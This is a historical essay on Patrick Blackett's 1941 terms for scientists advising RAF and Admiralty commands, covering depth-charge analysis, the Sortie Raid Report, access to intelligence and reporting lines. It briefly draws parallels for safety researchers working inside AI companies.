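# Blackett's terms for scientists advising military commands, and what they offer safety researchers in AI companies

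## Scientists in Britain's wartime commands and the 1941 memorandum

Operational research is the scientific study of operations already under way, to help the people in charge run them better. It took shape in Britain between about 1936 and 1942, when the armed forces brought civilian physicists, engineers, biologists and mathematicians into their headquarters to find out how radar, anti-aircraft guns, depth charges and bombers performed in use. American forces adopted it in 1942, mostly under the names operations research and operations analysis, and after the war it became a civilian profession.

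Patrick Blackett (1897–1974) did much to settle the terms on which these scientists worked. He was a physicist who had served as a naval officer in the First World War and would win the Nobel Prize in 1948. In September 1941 he explained to senior staff at the Admiralty, the ministry that ran the Royal Navy, the purpose of a group of scientists at a headquarters, what information it needed and where it should be placed. His notes for that talk, "Scientists at the Operational Level", became the closest thing the new field had to a charter.

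Blackett's terms dealt with the problem of an organisation that needs to hear findings it may not like from the people it employs to study its work. Companies that build AI models have the same problem with their safety researchers, who study whether those models are dangerous, deceptive or open to misuse. Like the wartime scientists, these researchers depend on the organisation they study for access to information and for the freedom to be candid about what they find. The record of the wartime commands is evidence about which arrangements protect that access and freedom.

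### The commands and the laboratories

The Air Ministry in London governed the Royal Air Force (RAF), which fought through separate commands. Fighter Command defended Britain against air attack, Bomber Command attacked Germany, and Coastal Command protected convoys and hunted German submarines (U-boats). A Commander-in-Chief headed each command and was responsible for its decisions. His air staff, the officers who planned and directed operations, worked at his headquarters. Each command directed groups, which directed stations and squadrons. Anti-Aircraft Command, which manned the guns, belonged to the Army, but Fighter Command directed its operations.

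Most government scientists worked outside the commands, in the technical establishments that designed and tested weapons and equipment. The RAF's oldest was at Farnborough. In May 1940 the government created a separate Ministry of Aircraft Production under Lord Beaverbrook, which took over research and development for the RAF. From then on the people who designed a bombsight and the people who used it answered to different ministers. Scientists at the establishments knew how a weapon behaved in trials, but the commands held the records of how it behaved in battle and had hardly anyone trained to interpret them.

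### From Bawdsey to Stanmore

Radar closed that gap first. The fullest account is the Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). It rests mainly on accounts the scientific sections wrote of themselves after the war, so its dates are more reliable than its praise.

In December 1934 the Air Ministry set up a committee under the chemist Henry Tizard to ask whether science could strengthen Britain's defence against bombers. Blackett was a member. Within months the radio physicist Robert Watson-Watt and a few colleagues were experimenting on the Suffolk coast, and by the end of July 1935 they could detect aircraft up to 39 miles away. The work soon moved to nearby Bawdsey Manor.

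Once radar had detected a bomber, the RAF still needed a way to guide a fighter to it. In 1936, at Tizard's instigation, a few RAF officers and one scientist, B. G. Dickins, began experiments at Biggin Hill in Kent on how to turn radar warnings into interceptions. Over eighteen months to two years they worked out the method that Fighter Command later used in the Battle of Britain. The radar stations measured distance to within a mile or two, but a single station's error in direction could misplace an aircraft by 20 miles. Staff in a "filter room" therefore had to combine reports from several stations into one track and pass it on before it was out of date. At Bawdsey, a small team under E. C. Williams worked on this stage, running test flights, reconstructing the tracks afterwards and measuring the errors. A. P. Rowe, who became Bawdsey's superintendent in 1938, seems to have coined the term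 "operational research" for this work that year.

The team found early on that RAF operators who had watched the screens for two or three hours a day over six months were better at reading them than the scientists, who knew the theory but lacked practice.

During the summer exercises of 1939 the team proved so useful that Fighter Command's head, Sir Hugh Dowding, asked for a permanent section at his headquarters at Stanmore, north-west of London. Another Bawdsey group, which had been studying how controllers directed fighters, joined it, and by the outbreak of war in September both were there under Harold Larnder, a communications engineer. It was unusual to put civilians into a fighting headquarters, and the Air Ministry's historians gave three reasons for it. Hardly anyone in uniform understood radar. The RAF's own technical officers tended to be more interested in the equipment than in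 the wider consequences of using it. And the scientists would send back to Bawdsey what they learned, so that the laboratory could build better sets.

For the first months Larnder's people mostly stood in the filter room and watched. They analysed almost every daylight raid that the fighters failed to intercept. Height was the hardest thing to establish. Only some stations could measure it, and they quite often reported a definite height for an aircraft that was too low for them to measure. Once, the reports on a single German Dornier contradicted one another, and one direct reading put it at 5,000 feet. The scientific observer settled on 18,000, and the fighters found it there. The scientists had to teach the filterers some elementary probability so that they could tell which readings to throw away.

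The group became the Operational Research Section (ORS) of Fighter Command about June 1941. By 1943 it had more than sixty members, including several botanists, graduates in English and geography, and a mineralogist who became an expert on aligning guns. Its work extended beyond telecommunications to searchlights, gunnery, training and the manpower squadrons used to keep aircraft flying. Fighter Command's wartime commander wrote in his despatch, published in The Gazette, that the practice started with problems inside his command and spread to every other command in the RAF.

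### Blackett's route to the Admiralty

Blackett worked on bombsight design at Farnborough before he began advising military commands. On 12 August 1940 the physiologist A. V. Hill, a fellow member of Tizard's committee, wrote to ask whether he would become scientific adviser to General Sir Frederick Pile, who ran Anti-Aircraft Command. *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Patrick Maynard Stuart Blackett* (Alton, Weiskittel and Latham-Jackson, 1979) quotes the letter, in which Hill wrote that Pile had picked Blackett out after three minutes' conversation and that Blackett would have "a very free hand".

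Blackett had started by September. Copp (1994), in *Operation Research and 21 Army Group*, describes the young scientists Blackett gathered as generalists; the Army called them "Blackett's Circus". Physiologists, mathematicians, physicists and surveyors spent night after night on gun sites during the London raids. One early job was to find out why radar sets in good order still gave the guns false aim. The team compared the aiming errors with the slope and surface of each site and with the metal huts around it, and found that the ground itself was interfering. No laboratory trial on a good site would have shown this. To correct the problem, crews laid mats of wire netting around the receiver to make a level, evenly conducting surface.

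In March 1941 Blackett moved to Coastal Command as scientific adviser to its Commander-in-Chief. In June he formed an ORS there, after Larnder had come to advise on how to build it. The section never had more than about 25 members, but six of them were or later became Fellows of the Royal Society. Copp thinks the move widened the subject, because Blackett could now work on tactics as well as technical faults. Anti-Aircraft Command had wanted its instruments to work properly, while Coastal Command still had to work out how to use aircraft against U-boats.

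| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1939 | Larnder's radar research section starts work at Fighter Command, Stanmore |
| September 1940 | Blackett forms his research group at Anti-Aircraft Command |
| March 1941 | Blackett becomes scientific adviser at Coastal Command |
| June 1941 | Coastal Command's ORS starts under Blackett; Larnder's group becomes the ORS of Fighter Command |
| 16 September 1941 | Blackett speaks to the Admiralty panel |
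| 18 September 1941 | Bomber Command formally establishes its ORS under Dickins |
| 10 December 1941 | Blackett's appointment at the Admiralty takes effect |

Blackett made his statement to the Admiralty while two RAF sections were running and a third was two days from its formal start. His terms described working practice more than they proposed an experiment, since the RAF already had what he was offering the Navy. The Admiralty made him its Chief Adviser on Operational Research, and from 1944 his title was Director of Naval Operational Research. The Navy's scientists worked from London and visited fleets and bases, whereas the RAF attached a section permanently to each command.

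### How the memorandum spread

Blackett dated the memorandum December 1941 when he reprinted it, and his biographer Bernard Lovell changed this to 31 October. The surviving notes carry 16 September in their title, and Alton and colleagues take that as the true date. The difference matters a little because the talk won Blackett his Admiralty post, and a December date would wrongly make the memorandum a product of that post.

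The memorandum spread quickly. *Patrick M. S. Blackett*, a biography by INFORMS, the American professional society for operations research, credits it with helping to define the subject and with making Blackett's name as its "dean". The United States Navy set up a group in 1942 to study the U-boat problem, and the Air Ministry names Blackett's paper as the inspiration. By August 1942 the British Army had operational research sections too. According to Hansard (1942), the record of parliamentary debates, the Minister of Supply told the Commons that seven were at work in Britain and the Middle East and that others were forming. The memorandum was only part of the reason for this growth, because Larnder's section had already convinced the air staff that such groups were worth having. The memorandum gave people in other services a short statement of the case.

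The public could not read the 1941 memorandum until 1948, when Blackett published it with a second wartime paper in an article in the British Association's journal. According to INFORMS's *The Origins of OR*, both papers later appeared in his book *Studies of War* (1962). The Air Ministry reprinted the memorandum as an appendix to its history in 1963.

The book collects several texts, which later writers easily merge into one doctrine. The 1941 memorandum covers what scientists in a headquarters are for, what material they use and whom they work with. The advice on technique comes from the second paper, "A note on certain aspects of the methodology of operational research", which dates from May 1943 and which Blackett sent to the sections as guidance on how to analyse operations. Blackett wrote *Operational Research* (1950) for the first issue of the subject's first journal, when the wartime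 emergency was over and the commanders had gone. His 1950 views on the scope of the subject are not terms that any wartime commander accepted.

### The five headings

Blackett opens the memorandum by saying that scientists should be close to operations so that the operational staff can get scientific advice on matters the technical establishments do not handle. The staff supply the outlook and the data, and the scientists supply methods of analysis. He reasons that the work must happen in or near the operations room because the records are too secret to send to the establishments.

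The longest part of the memorandum covers the analysis. In a typical job, the scientist first takes the records of some operation, such as six months of air attacks on U-boats, and works out numerically what the attacks achieved. The scientist then explains the result by relating it to the known performance of the weapons and to the other facts of the operation, and considers changing the tactics only after that. Blackett put great weight on the first step because operational staffs were often "unacquainted with what is actually being achieved".

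His own section had just finished work of this kind. E. J. Williams, a physicist who later succeeded him as its head, analysed Coastal Command's attacks on U-boats up to August 1941. About one attack in a hundred had definitely sunk its target, and another two or three probably had. Crews were dropping depth charges set to explode 100 to 150 feet down, or after a one-second delay. Yet in about 40 per cent of attacks the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds, and the standard 250-pound charge could destroy a U-boat only within some 15 to 20 feet. The crews were aiming at submarines that had had time to dive deep, which were by far the poorer targets. Williams concluded that crews should attack boats on or near the surface, with charges set to explode at shallower depths. The air staff already accepted that surfaced boats mattered most, but the settings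 had not changed to match. A detonator that would work at 25 feet did not arrive until July 1942. By the Air Ministry's figures, two or three in every hundred attacks on visible U-boats in 1941 destroyed the target. By 1944 roughly four in ten did, partly because of stronger explosives.

Blackett also wanted the sections to treat the first months of any new device's use as a continuation of its trials, because the services were sending weapons into battle almost untested. He added that the staff could sometimes arrange real operations to settle a doubtful point, such as which anti-submarine search pattern found more U-boats.

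The three remaining headings are short. Blackett wanted reports on operations to circulate widely, as far down as the aircrews, unless secrecy forbade it. On new equipment, he described a chain from a command, through a ministry department that he compared in part to a post office, to an establishment. Only people at the command end knew the operational facts, so scientists and staff there should frame the requests together. Otherwise the command might ask for something that it did not need or that nobody could build. He also said that the scientists should not become the only channel between the laboratories and the squadrons. Under organisation, he wanted the section to be an integral part of the command and work closely with its other departments.

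### Officers and probability

Blackett gave two reasons why the officers could not do this themselves. Many operations depend on probability and the theory of errors, in which, he wrote, serving officers "are in general not trained". The ablest officers also had to fill the important executive posts, so they had no time for detailed analysis.

The two answers support different remedies. If lack of training were the only problem, a command could send some of its officers on a course. Larnder's people in effect ran one when they taught the filterers which height readings to distrust. A course would help less with the lack of time, because an officer good enough to do the analysis is also needed elsewhere. Blackett wrote that the scientist very often finds the common-sense view to be correct and can then back it with numbers. When two officers insist on rival opinions, the scientist can sometimes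 show that each is right in a different month. Blackett wrote in *Scientists at the Operational Level* (1941) that numerical thinking helps "to avoid running the war by gusts of emotion".

In Blackett's example, a technical department calculates that weapon A is 50 per cent more efficient than weapon B. Over some period of real operations, A has two successes and B has four. Do these results show that B is the better weapon?

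To answer, he said, one needs a grasp of chance fluctuation, and he gave the standard formula for it, the Poisson distribution. If a target receives m hits on average in a given time, the chance that it receives exactly x hits in that time is

P(x) = e^(−m) × m^x / x!

where e is about 2.718 and x! means x multiplied by every whole number below it. The formula holds when hits occur independently and at a steady average rate. A weapon that averages three hits a month will, by this rule, score none at all in about one month out of twenty, with nothing wrong with it.

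Blackett left the sum there, but it is easy to finish. Suppose crews made equal numbers of attacks with each weapon and the department's calculation was right. Then if B averages m successes, A averages 1.5m, and the two together average 2.5m. Take the Poisson chance that A scores x and multiply it by the chance that B scores 6 − x. Then divide by the chance that the two together score six. The unknown m cancels out, which leaves

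P(A scores x of the 6) = 6! / (x! (6 − x)!) × 0.6^x × 0.4^(6−x)

The 0.6 is A's expected share of the successes, 1.5 divided by 2.5. The formula gives probabilities of 13.8 per cent for two successes, 3.7 per cent for one and 0.4 per cent for none. So the better weapon will do this badly or worse about 18 per cent of the time.

| What is really true | A's expected share of successes | Chance that A scores two or fewer of six |
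|---|---|---|
| A is 50 per cent better, equal attacks | 60% | 18% |
| The weapons are equally good, equal attacks | 50% | 34% |
| B is twice as good, equal attacks | 33% | 68% |
| A is 50 per cent better, but crews used B twice as often | 43% | 49% |

The score is some evidence for B. A result of exactly two against four is about 2.4 times as likely if B is twice as good as it is if the department was right. A staff officer who already doubted the department's trials could reasonably lean towards B, but one with good reason to trust them should keep A and wait. Neither would have proof, and an officer who withdrew A on the strength of six successes would run a fair risk of discarding the better weapon.

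The last row of the table causes the most difficulty in practice, because a bare count of successes leaves out how many attacks crews made with each weapon. If they used B more often, the score is what one would expect from a superior A. More data would settle the comparison quickly. If the score had been twenty against forty in equal numbers of attacks, a weapon that really was 50 per cent better would have done that badly less than once in ten thousand times. But a scientist could not do Blackett's calculation without the number of attacks, the conditions in which crews made them and the results of the failed attacks, all of which were in the combat reports and track charts at headquarters.

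## Access to operational records and secret intelligence

Blackett wanted a section to work from "the material to be found in an operation room". He named signals, track charts, combat reports and weather information, each of which supplied information the others lacked. Combat reports recorded what happened when crews met the enemy, and track charts showed how far crews had flown without meeting anyone, so an analyst could turn a count of combats into a rate. Weather records helped to show whether a month's poor results were due to the crews or the weather.

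The scientists needed to work at headquarters because the records were too secret to send to the technical establishments, but this left open how much they could see there. A headquarters holds papers that most of its officers may not read, and Blackett's list of records ended in "etc.", which left its limits unclear. In practice, the scientists saw ordinary records fairly freely, but much of the secret intelligence reached them as finished estimates. Some of the records they needed were created only after they asked for them.

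### The Sortie Raid Report

Existing reports often lacked the fact an analyst wanted because nobody had thought to ask the crew for it. The sections therefore designed forms, and the Air Ministry's historians say that a large proportion of the analysis relied on them. The best documented is Bomber Command's Sortie Raid Report. The idea came from a conference of group commanders on 9 August 1941, and the form closely followed one that No. 5 Group already used. No. 5 Group tried the new version in November and December 1941, and all the operational groups adopted it on 1 April 1942.

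When a bomber returned, an intelligence officer at the squadron questioned the crew and sent the answers through the group to headquarters. Section A of the report covered what the squadron knew before take-off, such as the bomb load and how many operations the captain had flown. Section B was for urgent news, such as a sighting of enemy ships, which the officer telephoned to the group at once. Section C had 17 numbered items. The crew had to give the target they had attacked, the minute, height, heading and airspeed at which they bombed, what was in the bombsight, where they had dropped any other bombs and what had damaged the aircraft. Headquarters removed questions as soon as it could do without them, to spare tired crews and overworked officers.

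A specimen record for a raid on Munich on the night of 2–3 October 1943 shows the level of detail. Pilot Officer Smith, who had flown a full tour of 30 operations and eight more in a second, bombed at 21:31 from 18,000 feet. The crew had seen red and green marker bombs burst, but no red ones were in sight when they bombed. They aimed at the middle of the greens, one of which had burst at 21:29. One 1,000-pound bomb stuck, and they jettisoned it half an hour later. Ice had made them lose 2,000 feet of height and run several minutes late.

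The analysts used these reports to draw a chart so big that they called it the "Table-cloth". Each column stood for one minute of the raid and each half-inch square for one aircraft. In the square they wrote the squadron number and aircraft letter, with a coloured symbol for what the crew had aimed at and another if the analysts had plotted the crew's photograph. They entered the Pathfinders, the crews who marked the target for the others, above the main force. A green marker that burned for seven minutes became a green line seven columns long, and a row of dots showed when crews reported seeing markers burst. An analyst could see which markers were alight when any crew bombed, and the burst times helped to identify German decoys.

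The work soon became too much to do with pencil and paper alone. The section's own history, LMH Archive's *Operational Research in Bomber Command*, has a chapter on its Hollerith machines, which sorted and counted punched cards, and appendices on the forms for coding raid reports.

The form's largest gap was that only crews who returned could answer it, and no redesign could fix that. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked in the section as a young man, recalled in *A Failure of Intelligence* (2006) that his superior, Reuben Smeed, went to London each week to interview one or two "evaders", airmen who had come down in occupied Europe and made their way home. About one in a hundred of the airmen shot down got home this way. Most evaders had seen no fighter before the cannon fire hit them, a clue to the Germans' upward-firing guns that was missed at the time.

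The gap may have affected even simple counts. Heavy bombers had room for 18,000 rounds of machine-gun ammunition, weighing more than 1,000 pounds. The section found that 2,000 rounds in the rear turret were enough for 99 per cent of combats and 550 were enough for three-quarters. It recommended that bombers on night operations carry no more than 3,000 rounds for that turret, which could hold 10,000. The combat figures presumably came from gunners who got home, so they would have left out any crew that ran out of ammunition and died, though the section allowed a generous margin.

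### From attack reports to a depth setting

E. J. Williams's study of depth charges at Coastal Command shows how much a scientist could do with ordinary reports. According to Lancaster University's account of the section's work, planners had chosen the old depth settings, 100 or 150 feet, by estimating how long a U-boat would have between sighting the aircraft and the explosion, and how deep it could dive in that time.

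Williams found that a few attacks had sunk a U-boat, or probably had, and another 15 per cent had done some damage. More than four in five had achieved nothing. The most important breakdown was by how long the boat had been out of sight when attacked. About 40 per cent of the boats were still visible or had been gone for less than 15 seconds.

Those seconds mattered because a crew could only guess where a submerged boat had gone. Walton, in a 2015 paper on Coastal Command's scientists, writes that a U-boat could briefly sustain 8 knots under water. That is about 13.5 feet a second. After 15 seconds the boat could be 200 feet from where it disappeared, and after 30 seconds 400 feet, at a depth the crew did not know. Crews dropped several charges in a line, called a stick, but each charge was lethal to 20 feet at most, so a stick covered little of the area where the boat might be.

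Williams estimated that a U-boat on the surface or just under it was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been submerged for longer. If that ratio applies to each attack, and each poor chance counts as 1, then in every hundred attacks the 40 good chances count as 400 and the 60 poor ones as 60. The settings were therefore wrong for nearly nine-tenths of the U-boats that aircraft could hope to sink.

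The table, which is based on a lethal distance of 20 feet, shows how wrong they were. The hull of a surfaced U-boat lies in roughly the top 15 feet of water.

| Period | Depth setting | Depths within 20 feet of the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Until late 1941 | 100 feet | 80 to 120 feet |
| From the end of 1941 | 50 feet, but as deep as 65 in practice | 30 to 70 feet, or 45 to 85 |
| From summer 1942 | 25 feet | 5 to 45 feet |

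A paper of December 1939 had already pointed out that many U-boats were near the surface when aircraft attacked and that chasing long-submerged ones achieved little, but it had not changed the depth-charge settings. It drew on three months of war, while Williams had two years of attack reports and could put numbers on both points.

Williams's section also wanted a stronger explosive. The chance that a U-boat lies partly inside the lethal sphere grows with the cube of the sphere's radius, so a radius 20 per cent larger would raise the chance of a kill by about 75 per cent. How much a stronger explosive would extend the radius depended on how the force of the explosion fell with distance. By Lancaster University's account, the Admiralty believed that the force fell in proportion to distance, but the section found that it fell more nearly with the square. Doubling the power of a charge would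 then multiply the radius by 1.4 and the chance of a kill by 2.8, whereas the Admiralty's rule implied factors of two and eight. The depth setting was therefore the better place to start.

Both changes came slowly. The Admiralty controlled the supply of explosives and gave torpedoes and the Hedgehog, a ship-mounted anti-submarine mortar, priority over RAF depth charges. Charges with the stronger filling, Torpex, reached Coastal Command only in April 1942. By the end of 1941 the depth setting had come down to 50 feet. The section objected that this was still too deep, especially since fuse errors could add another 15 feet. A detonator that worked at 25 feet did not arrive until July 1942.

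Coastal Command then turned Williams's reasoning into an order, using Tactical Instruction 41 to tell crews to set their 250-pound charges at 25 feet. It also told pilots that an attack was most unlikely to succeed if the U-boat had been under for more than 30 seconds when the charges went off. It generally advised them not to attack after that unless there was clear evidence that the boat was diving slowly.

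In the second half of 1942, 7 per cent of attacks sank a U-boat. The shallow detonator and the new explosive had arrived within about three months of each other, so that figure cannot show how much each contributed.

### Photographs, plots and decrypts

Coastal Command's section also wanted photographs to measure how close the charges fell. In the summer of 1943 crews photographed about two-thirds of their attacks, but only about a quarter of the attacks yielded a picture good enough to assess. Nearly two-thirds of the pictures came from hand-held cameras, and a quarter of those were usable, compared with more than half of those from a fixed camera with a mirror. Even then the picture sometimes lacked the U-boat or the horizon, or the crew had started the camera too late. The section's solution to late starts was to wire the camera to the bomb release.

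In April 1941, according to HistoryNet, Blackett visited the Navy's command centre in Liverpool, where a wall chart showed the known positions of U-boats west of Britain. He knew how many hours Coastal Command's aircraft were flying and roughly how long U-boats stayed on the surface. He worked out on the back of an envelope that the aircraft should have been seeing four times as many U-boats as they were.

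Blackett could not have learned from Coastal Command's own reports how many U-boats were escaping unseen, because the reports covered only the boats that crews saw. The section found that nearly 40 per cent of those were already diving and another 20 per cent had only a periscope showing. A boat that saw the aircraft early enough to dive unseen did not appear in the reports. The chart supplied the number of boats that crews could have seen, which implied that about three in four were getting away.

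HistoryNet credits Blackett with finding that the cause was the aircraft's black night-bombing paint, which stood out against a pale sky. Coastal Command repainted them white underneath. The Air Ministry's historians give him less credit. No. 15 Group had asked to paint its aircraft light blue in the spring of 1941, before the section existed, and the scientists encouraged the experiment.

In two reports of 1942 Williams gave the same kind of reasoning a general form:

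u = a × h × S × D

Here u is the number of sightings, a is the speed of the aircraft and h is the hours they flew. D is the number of surfaced U-boats per square mile, and S is the effective width of the strip an aircraft searches. Coastal Command knew u, a and h. Anyone who also knew D could work out S, which measures how well the search is going.

If aircraft fly 5,000 hours at 120 miles an hour over water with one surfaced boat in every 10,000 square miles, and report 120 sightings, S is 2 miles. If the same flying brings 60 sightings the next month and the density of surfaced boats has not changed, S has halved, and the analysts have reason to suspect a new German device. Such a device appeared in 1942. Walton writes that the section had been puzzling over radar contacts that vanished, and that by the autumn its analysis, together with intelligence, showed that U-boats carried receivers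 to detect the radar.

The weak point was D, which came from the Admiralty. The Air Ministry's historians say that the Admiralty based it on direction finding (taking bearings on a U-boat's radio), observed cycles of activity and "other information". The historians thought the density in the Bay of Biscay was probably accurate to within 20 per cent at times. They published in 1963, when Britain's wartime reading of German naval ciphers, known as Ultra, was still secret, so they could not have named decrypts even if these were the Admiralty's best evidence. The "other information" very probably included decrypts.

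Coastal Command's analysts used signals intelligence. They advised the command to concentrate its air escorts on convoys under threat rather than cover them all, and Walton reports that signals intelligence could identify those convoys with about 90 per cent reliability. It is unclear which of the scientists knew where the information came from. They did not need to know, since the Admiralty kept its sources to itself and passed on a figure. Public accounts by insiders came late, and include the 1977 papers by Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles in *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic*. Patrick Beesly had been deputy chief of the Admiralty's Submarine Plotting Room, and Kenneth Knowles had headed the Atlantic section of the intelligence staff at American fleet headquarters.

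The United States Navy's analysts also worked from a finished product, a daily estimate of U-boat positions that fleet headquarters drew up from all its sources. Behrens (1954), in *Effects on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence from Decryption of Allied Communication*, notes that the analysts tested its accuracy, partly by comparing the predicted positions with attacks on convoys. An analyst can therefore check a secret estimate without knowing its source, as long as later events show whether it was right. A safety researcher given a summary instead of an AI company's logs could do the same, but this would catch only the errors that show up in results.

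The American analysts had no way to detect another error in their measurements of how well U-boats found convoys. For long periods, and most successfully between January and May 1943, the Germans were reading the Allied convoy cipher. They learned sailing dates, rendezvous points, changes of route and even Allied estimates of where their own U-boats were. After the war Behrens used the captured war diary of the German submarine command to estimate that timely decrypts had doubled the rate at which U-boats made contact, and that they probably accounted for more than 60 extra sinkings. The Allies changed the cipher in June 1943, but the analysts learned only after the war how the decrypts had affected their figures.

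### Squadrons, meetings and the move to Garston

Blackett had written that a section might work at groups, stations or squadrons as circumstances required. Fighter Command took this furthest. One of its scientists, E. J. Smith, qualified as a radar operator and flew on night operations against the enemy, which the Air Ministry's historians considered an inestimable advantage. Coastal Command's scientists visited stations too. According to HistoryNet, one base commander greeted T. E. Easterfield with "Another of these scientists! What the hell can they find to do?" Easterfield had come to study maintenance, and his work led to a schedule that doubled the hours each aircraft could fly in a month.

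Bomber Command was more restrictive. Dyson recalled that it disliked civilians wandering around operational squadrons collecting information, so he and his colleagues mostly stayed in their offices at headquarters. Sebastian Pease, who was in charge of a precise navigation system called G-H, was the exception among the younger scientists. Only a few aircraft carried G-H, and Pease spent most of his time with their crews, making sure they knew how to use it. Dyson thought Pease was the only one of the group really helping to win the war.

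Dyson's account is a junior analyst's memory, written down some sixty years later, and the rule had other exceptions. The section posted a scientist to No. 100 Group when that group took over radio counter-measures in December 1943. Canadian scientists represented it at No. 6 Group, and some worked as damage inspectors. But those posts were tied to particular equipment or duties, while Dyson's complaint was about the freedom to go and look.

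Scientists could also be left out of meetings. In the early days at Coastal Command, the staff met without a representative of the section and decided to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace the 250-pound depth charge. The Air Ministry's historians wrote that this was almost certainly a mistake, and that a 100-pound bomb would have been better if the command had needed a substitute at all. The 600-pound bomb still went into service, and Tactical Instruction 41 lists it beside the depth charge.

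In 1943 Fighter Command's section moved a few miles from Stanmore to Garston, near Watford, which separated it from the operations and intelligence branches. The historians say that its work "soon fell below standard". The section later returned to headquarters. The historians give no measure of the decline, and it may have had other causes, since the section had been supplying the heads of most of the new sections at home and overseas.

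The episode bears on Blackett's reasoning because the scientists at Garston still belonged to the command and could presumably still read the same papers. If so, secrecy was not the main reason for keeping analysts close to operations. They needed to be near officers who could tell them what had gone wrong that week and what a report had left out.

### Routine statistics

Useful findings could also lead to routine work that took up the scientists' time. In the first months of the war, a scientist in Fighter Command's filter room noticed that the tracks of low-flying German aircraft off the Thames estuary faded out at certain points, and suggested to the naval liaison officer next door that the aircraft might be laying mines there. The Admiralty acted on the tip with immediate results, and then wanted the same service regularly. This was the section's first routine duty, and junior civilians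 did it until the RAF took over.

Demands on the section grew in late 1940. As the German night raids became heavier, it began a nightly analysis of defensive sorties, counting attempted interceptions, radar detections, sightings and combats by type of enemy activity and state of the moon. Committees under the Air Minister and the Prime Minister used the figures. Blackett's memorandum would have allowed this work. He wrote that a section should not in general concern itself with "hot news", but should be prepared to do so on specific request.

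The historians judged that statistical work inflated the staff of Fighter Command's section and diluted its quality, until it tended to lose its best research characteristics. Besides wasting hours, spending their days filling in tables that someone else has specified makes scientists less likely to notice important questions, which the sections often had to find themselves. The Naval Submarine League's review of *Blackett's War*, a modern history by Stephen Budiansky, cites Blackett's remark that in most of the important cases the scientists, not the operational staffs, had found the vital problems. The reviewer thinks this was true of the depth charges.

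Bomber Command's research section gave the counting to a small subsection with punched-card machines. At Coastal Command, a separate statistical bureau took over the counting, and the research section, which averaged about 16 scientists, stayed out of routine work.

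## Whom the analysts reported to

Blackett's second term was that the section should belong to the command, and its head should report directly to the Commander-in-Chief, not to a laboratory or a ministry. Who could give the section orders partly determined whether it did research or filled in other people's tables.

Larnder, who by then ran Coastal Command's section, restated the rule in June 1943. He wrote that the sections were "solely responsible" to the Commander-in-Chief of their own command. That officer had the main say in what they worked on, and their "absolute and paramount duty" was to serve the command's interests.

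One reason for the rule was trust. Wakelam (2011), in *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing*, explains that Bomber Command's section needed to know about tactics, training, maintenance and the effects of weapons, which required a close relationship with the commander and his staff. Officers would probably have been slower to give records of their failures to analysts who reported to someone else.

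### The radar laboratory's "sales agency"

The Telecommunications Research Establishment, the successor to Bawdsey, supplied the RAF's radar and some of the analysts. The Air Ministry's historians mention a tendency for the sections to act as a "sales agency" for the laboratory's devices, a tendency the sections resisted.

In the autumn of 1940 the laboratory lent J. C. Kendrew to Coastal Command, whose signals staff were unfamiliar with the new airborne radar for finding ships. Kendrew toured the squadrons that were getting the sets, taught them about the equipment and kept the command in touch with the laboratory and the Ministry of Aircraft Production. The historians do not count this as operational research. By the middle of 1941 the command also needed someone to measure how well the sets worked on operations. It would have been awkward for a scientist to report that the sets did not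 work well if his employer had designed them and he had just spent months promoting them.

Fighter Command's section was in a better position to criticise. It took a considerable part in the December 1941 trials of Mark III "identification friend or foe", equipment that answered a radar signal to show that an aircraft was friendly, and helped to plan how radar stations would use it. The section criticised the system throughout, and the weaknesses it predicted in a note to the Chief Signals Officer did appear.

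Scientists who belonged to a command were still not neutral about equipment. Coastal Command's section pushed the development of a low-level bombsight, wrote the instructions for it and visited stations to help bring it in. The sight failed because it worked only at a preset height and was too sensitive to errors in that height. In 1941 the same scientists had been pessimistic about the Mark III sight, which came into use in mid-1943 and was the only successful one. Even then, crews sank more U-boats by judging the moment of release by eye.

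The Army tried the opposite arrangement. In May 1941, two months after Blackett left Anti-Aircraft Command, the group he had built there became part of the Army's radar laboratory and answered to the Ministry of Supply, which provided the Army's equipment. A year later the group was starting to study military operations, but it still worked mainly on improving new weapons and equipment. By then the ministry shared control with the War Office, the Army's own ministry. In August 1942 an MP asked which officer was responsible for the sections' work, and according to Hansard the minister named both the Scientific Adviser to the Army Council and a controller in the Ministry of Supply.

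In February 1943 the group separated from the laboratory and became the Army Operational Research Group. It expanded into eight sections, whose subjects now included infantry operations and co-operation with aircraft. The timing fits Blackett's reasoning, but the group's work would probably have broadened whoever it reported to, because the Army was also preparing for large campaigns on land.

### Rank and access

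In the RAF's home commands the head of a section was usually called Scientific Adviser to the Commander-in-Chief and could see him whenever necessary. The title came into wider use, and in a lecture to engineers that November, Appleton (1945), who headed the government's civil research department, assumed that a commander-in-chief in the field would have a scientific adviser.

The adviser was a Principal Scientific Officer, a grade equivalent to wing commander, which made him junior to the heads of the air staff branches whose work he examined. Most of the scientists thought they should hold ranks equivalent to those of the officers they dealt with. The heads of sections rose to the grade of Superintendent, with the honorary rank of group captain, only in the last stage of the war. Until then, an adviser's direct access to the person who could overrule a branch head partly made up for his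 low rank.

Even at home, analysts did not always report directly to the commander. Dickins, the head of Bomber Command's section, answered to the Senior Air Staff Officer, who ran the air staff, and later to the Deputy Commander-in-Chief, when the RAF created that post. He kept the right to see the Commander-in-Chief at any time, but most business went through the staff. In the summer of 1942, for example, three senior officers commented on a report about attacks on Essen before it reached the Commander-in-Chief, Sir Arthur Harris, who sent it on to the bomber groups.

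The two surviving descriptions of how Dickins used his access are hard to reconcile. According to Wakelam, Dickins wrote that his commanders always welcomed frank opinions and advice, even when they had not asked for them. Dyson said in an interview for Web of Stories that Dickins never told Harris anything Harris did not want to hear, and that this made Dickins useless.

Neither man was neutral. Dickins was describing his own section, and Gordon, reviewing Wakelam's *The Science of Bombing*, complains that 21 of the first 30 notes in one chapter cite Dickins's account. Dyson can hardly have been present at many of their conversations. The wartime minutes that Wakelam found support Dickins up to a point. The Essen report told the command that only its most determined crews were fighting their way to the target while weaker ones might hold back, and senior officers praised it for saying so.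 But this unwelcome finding was about crews and methods, and it called for better tactics without questioning what Harris was trying to do.

Access to the commander also took up time. By mid-1943 Larnder had so many junior scientists to direct at Coastal Command that he was in danger of neglecting the matters the Commander-in-Chief cared about most, so he appointed a deputy and divided the section into four groups, each with a leader.

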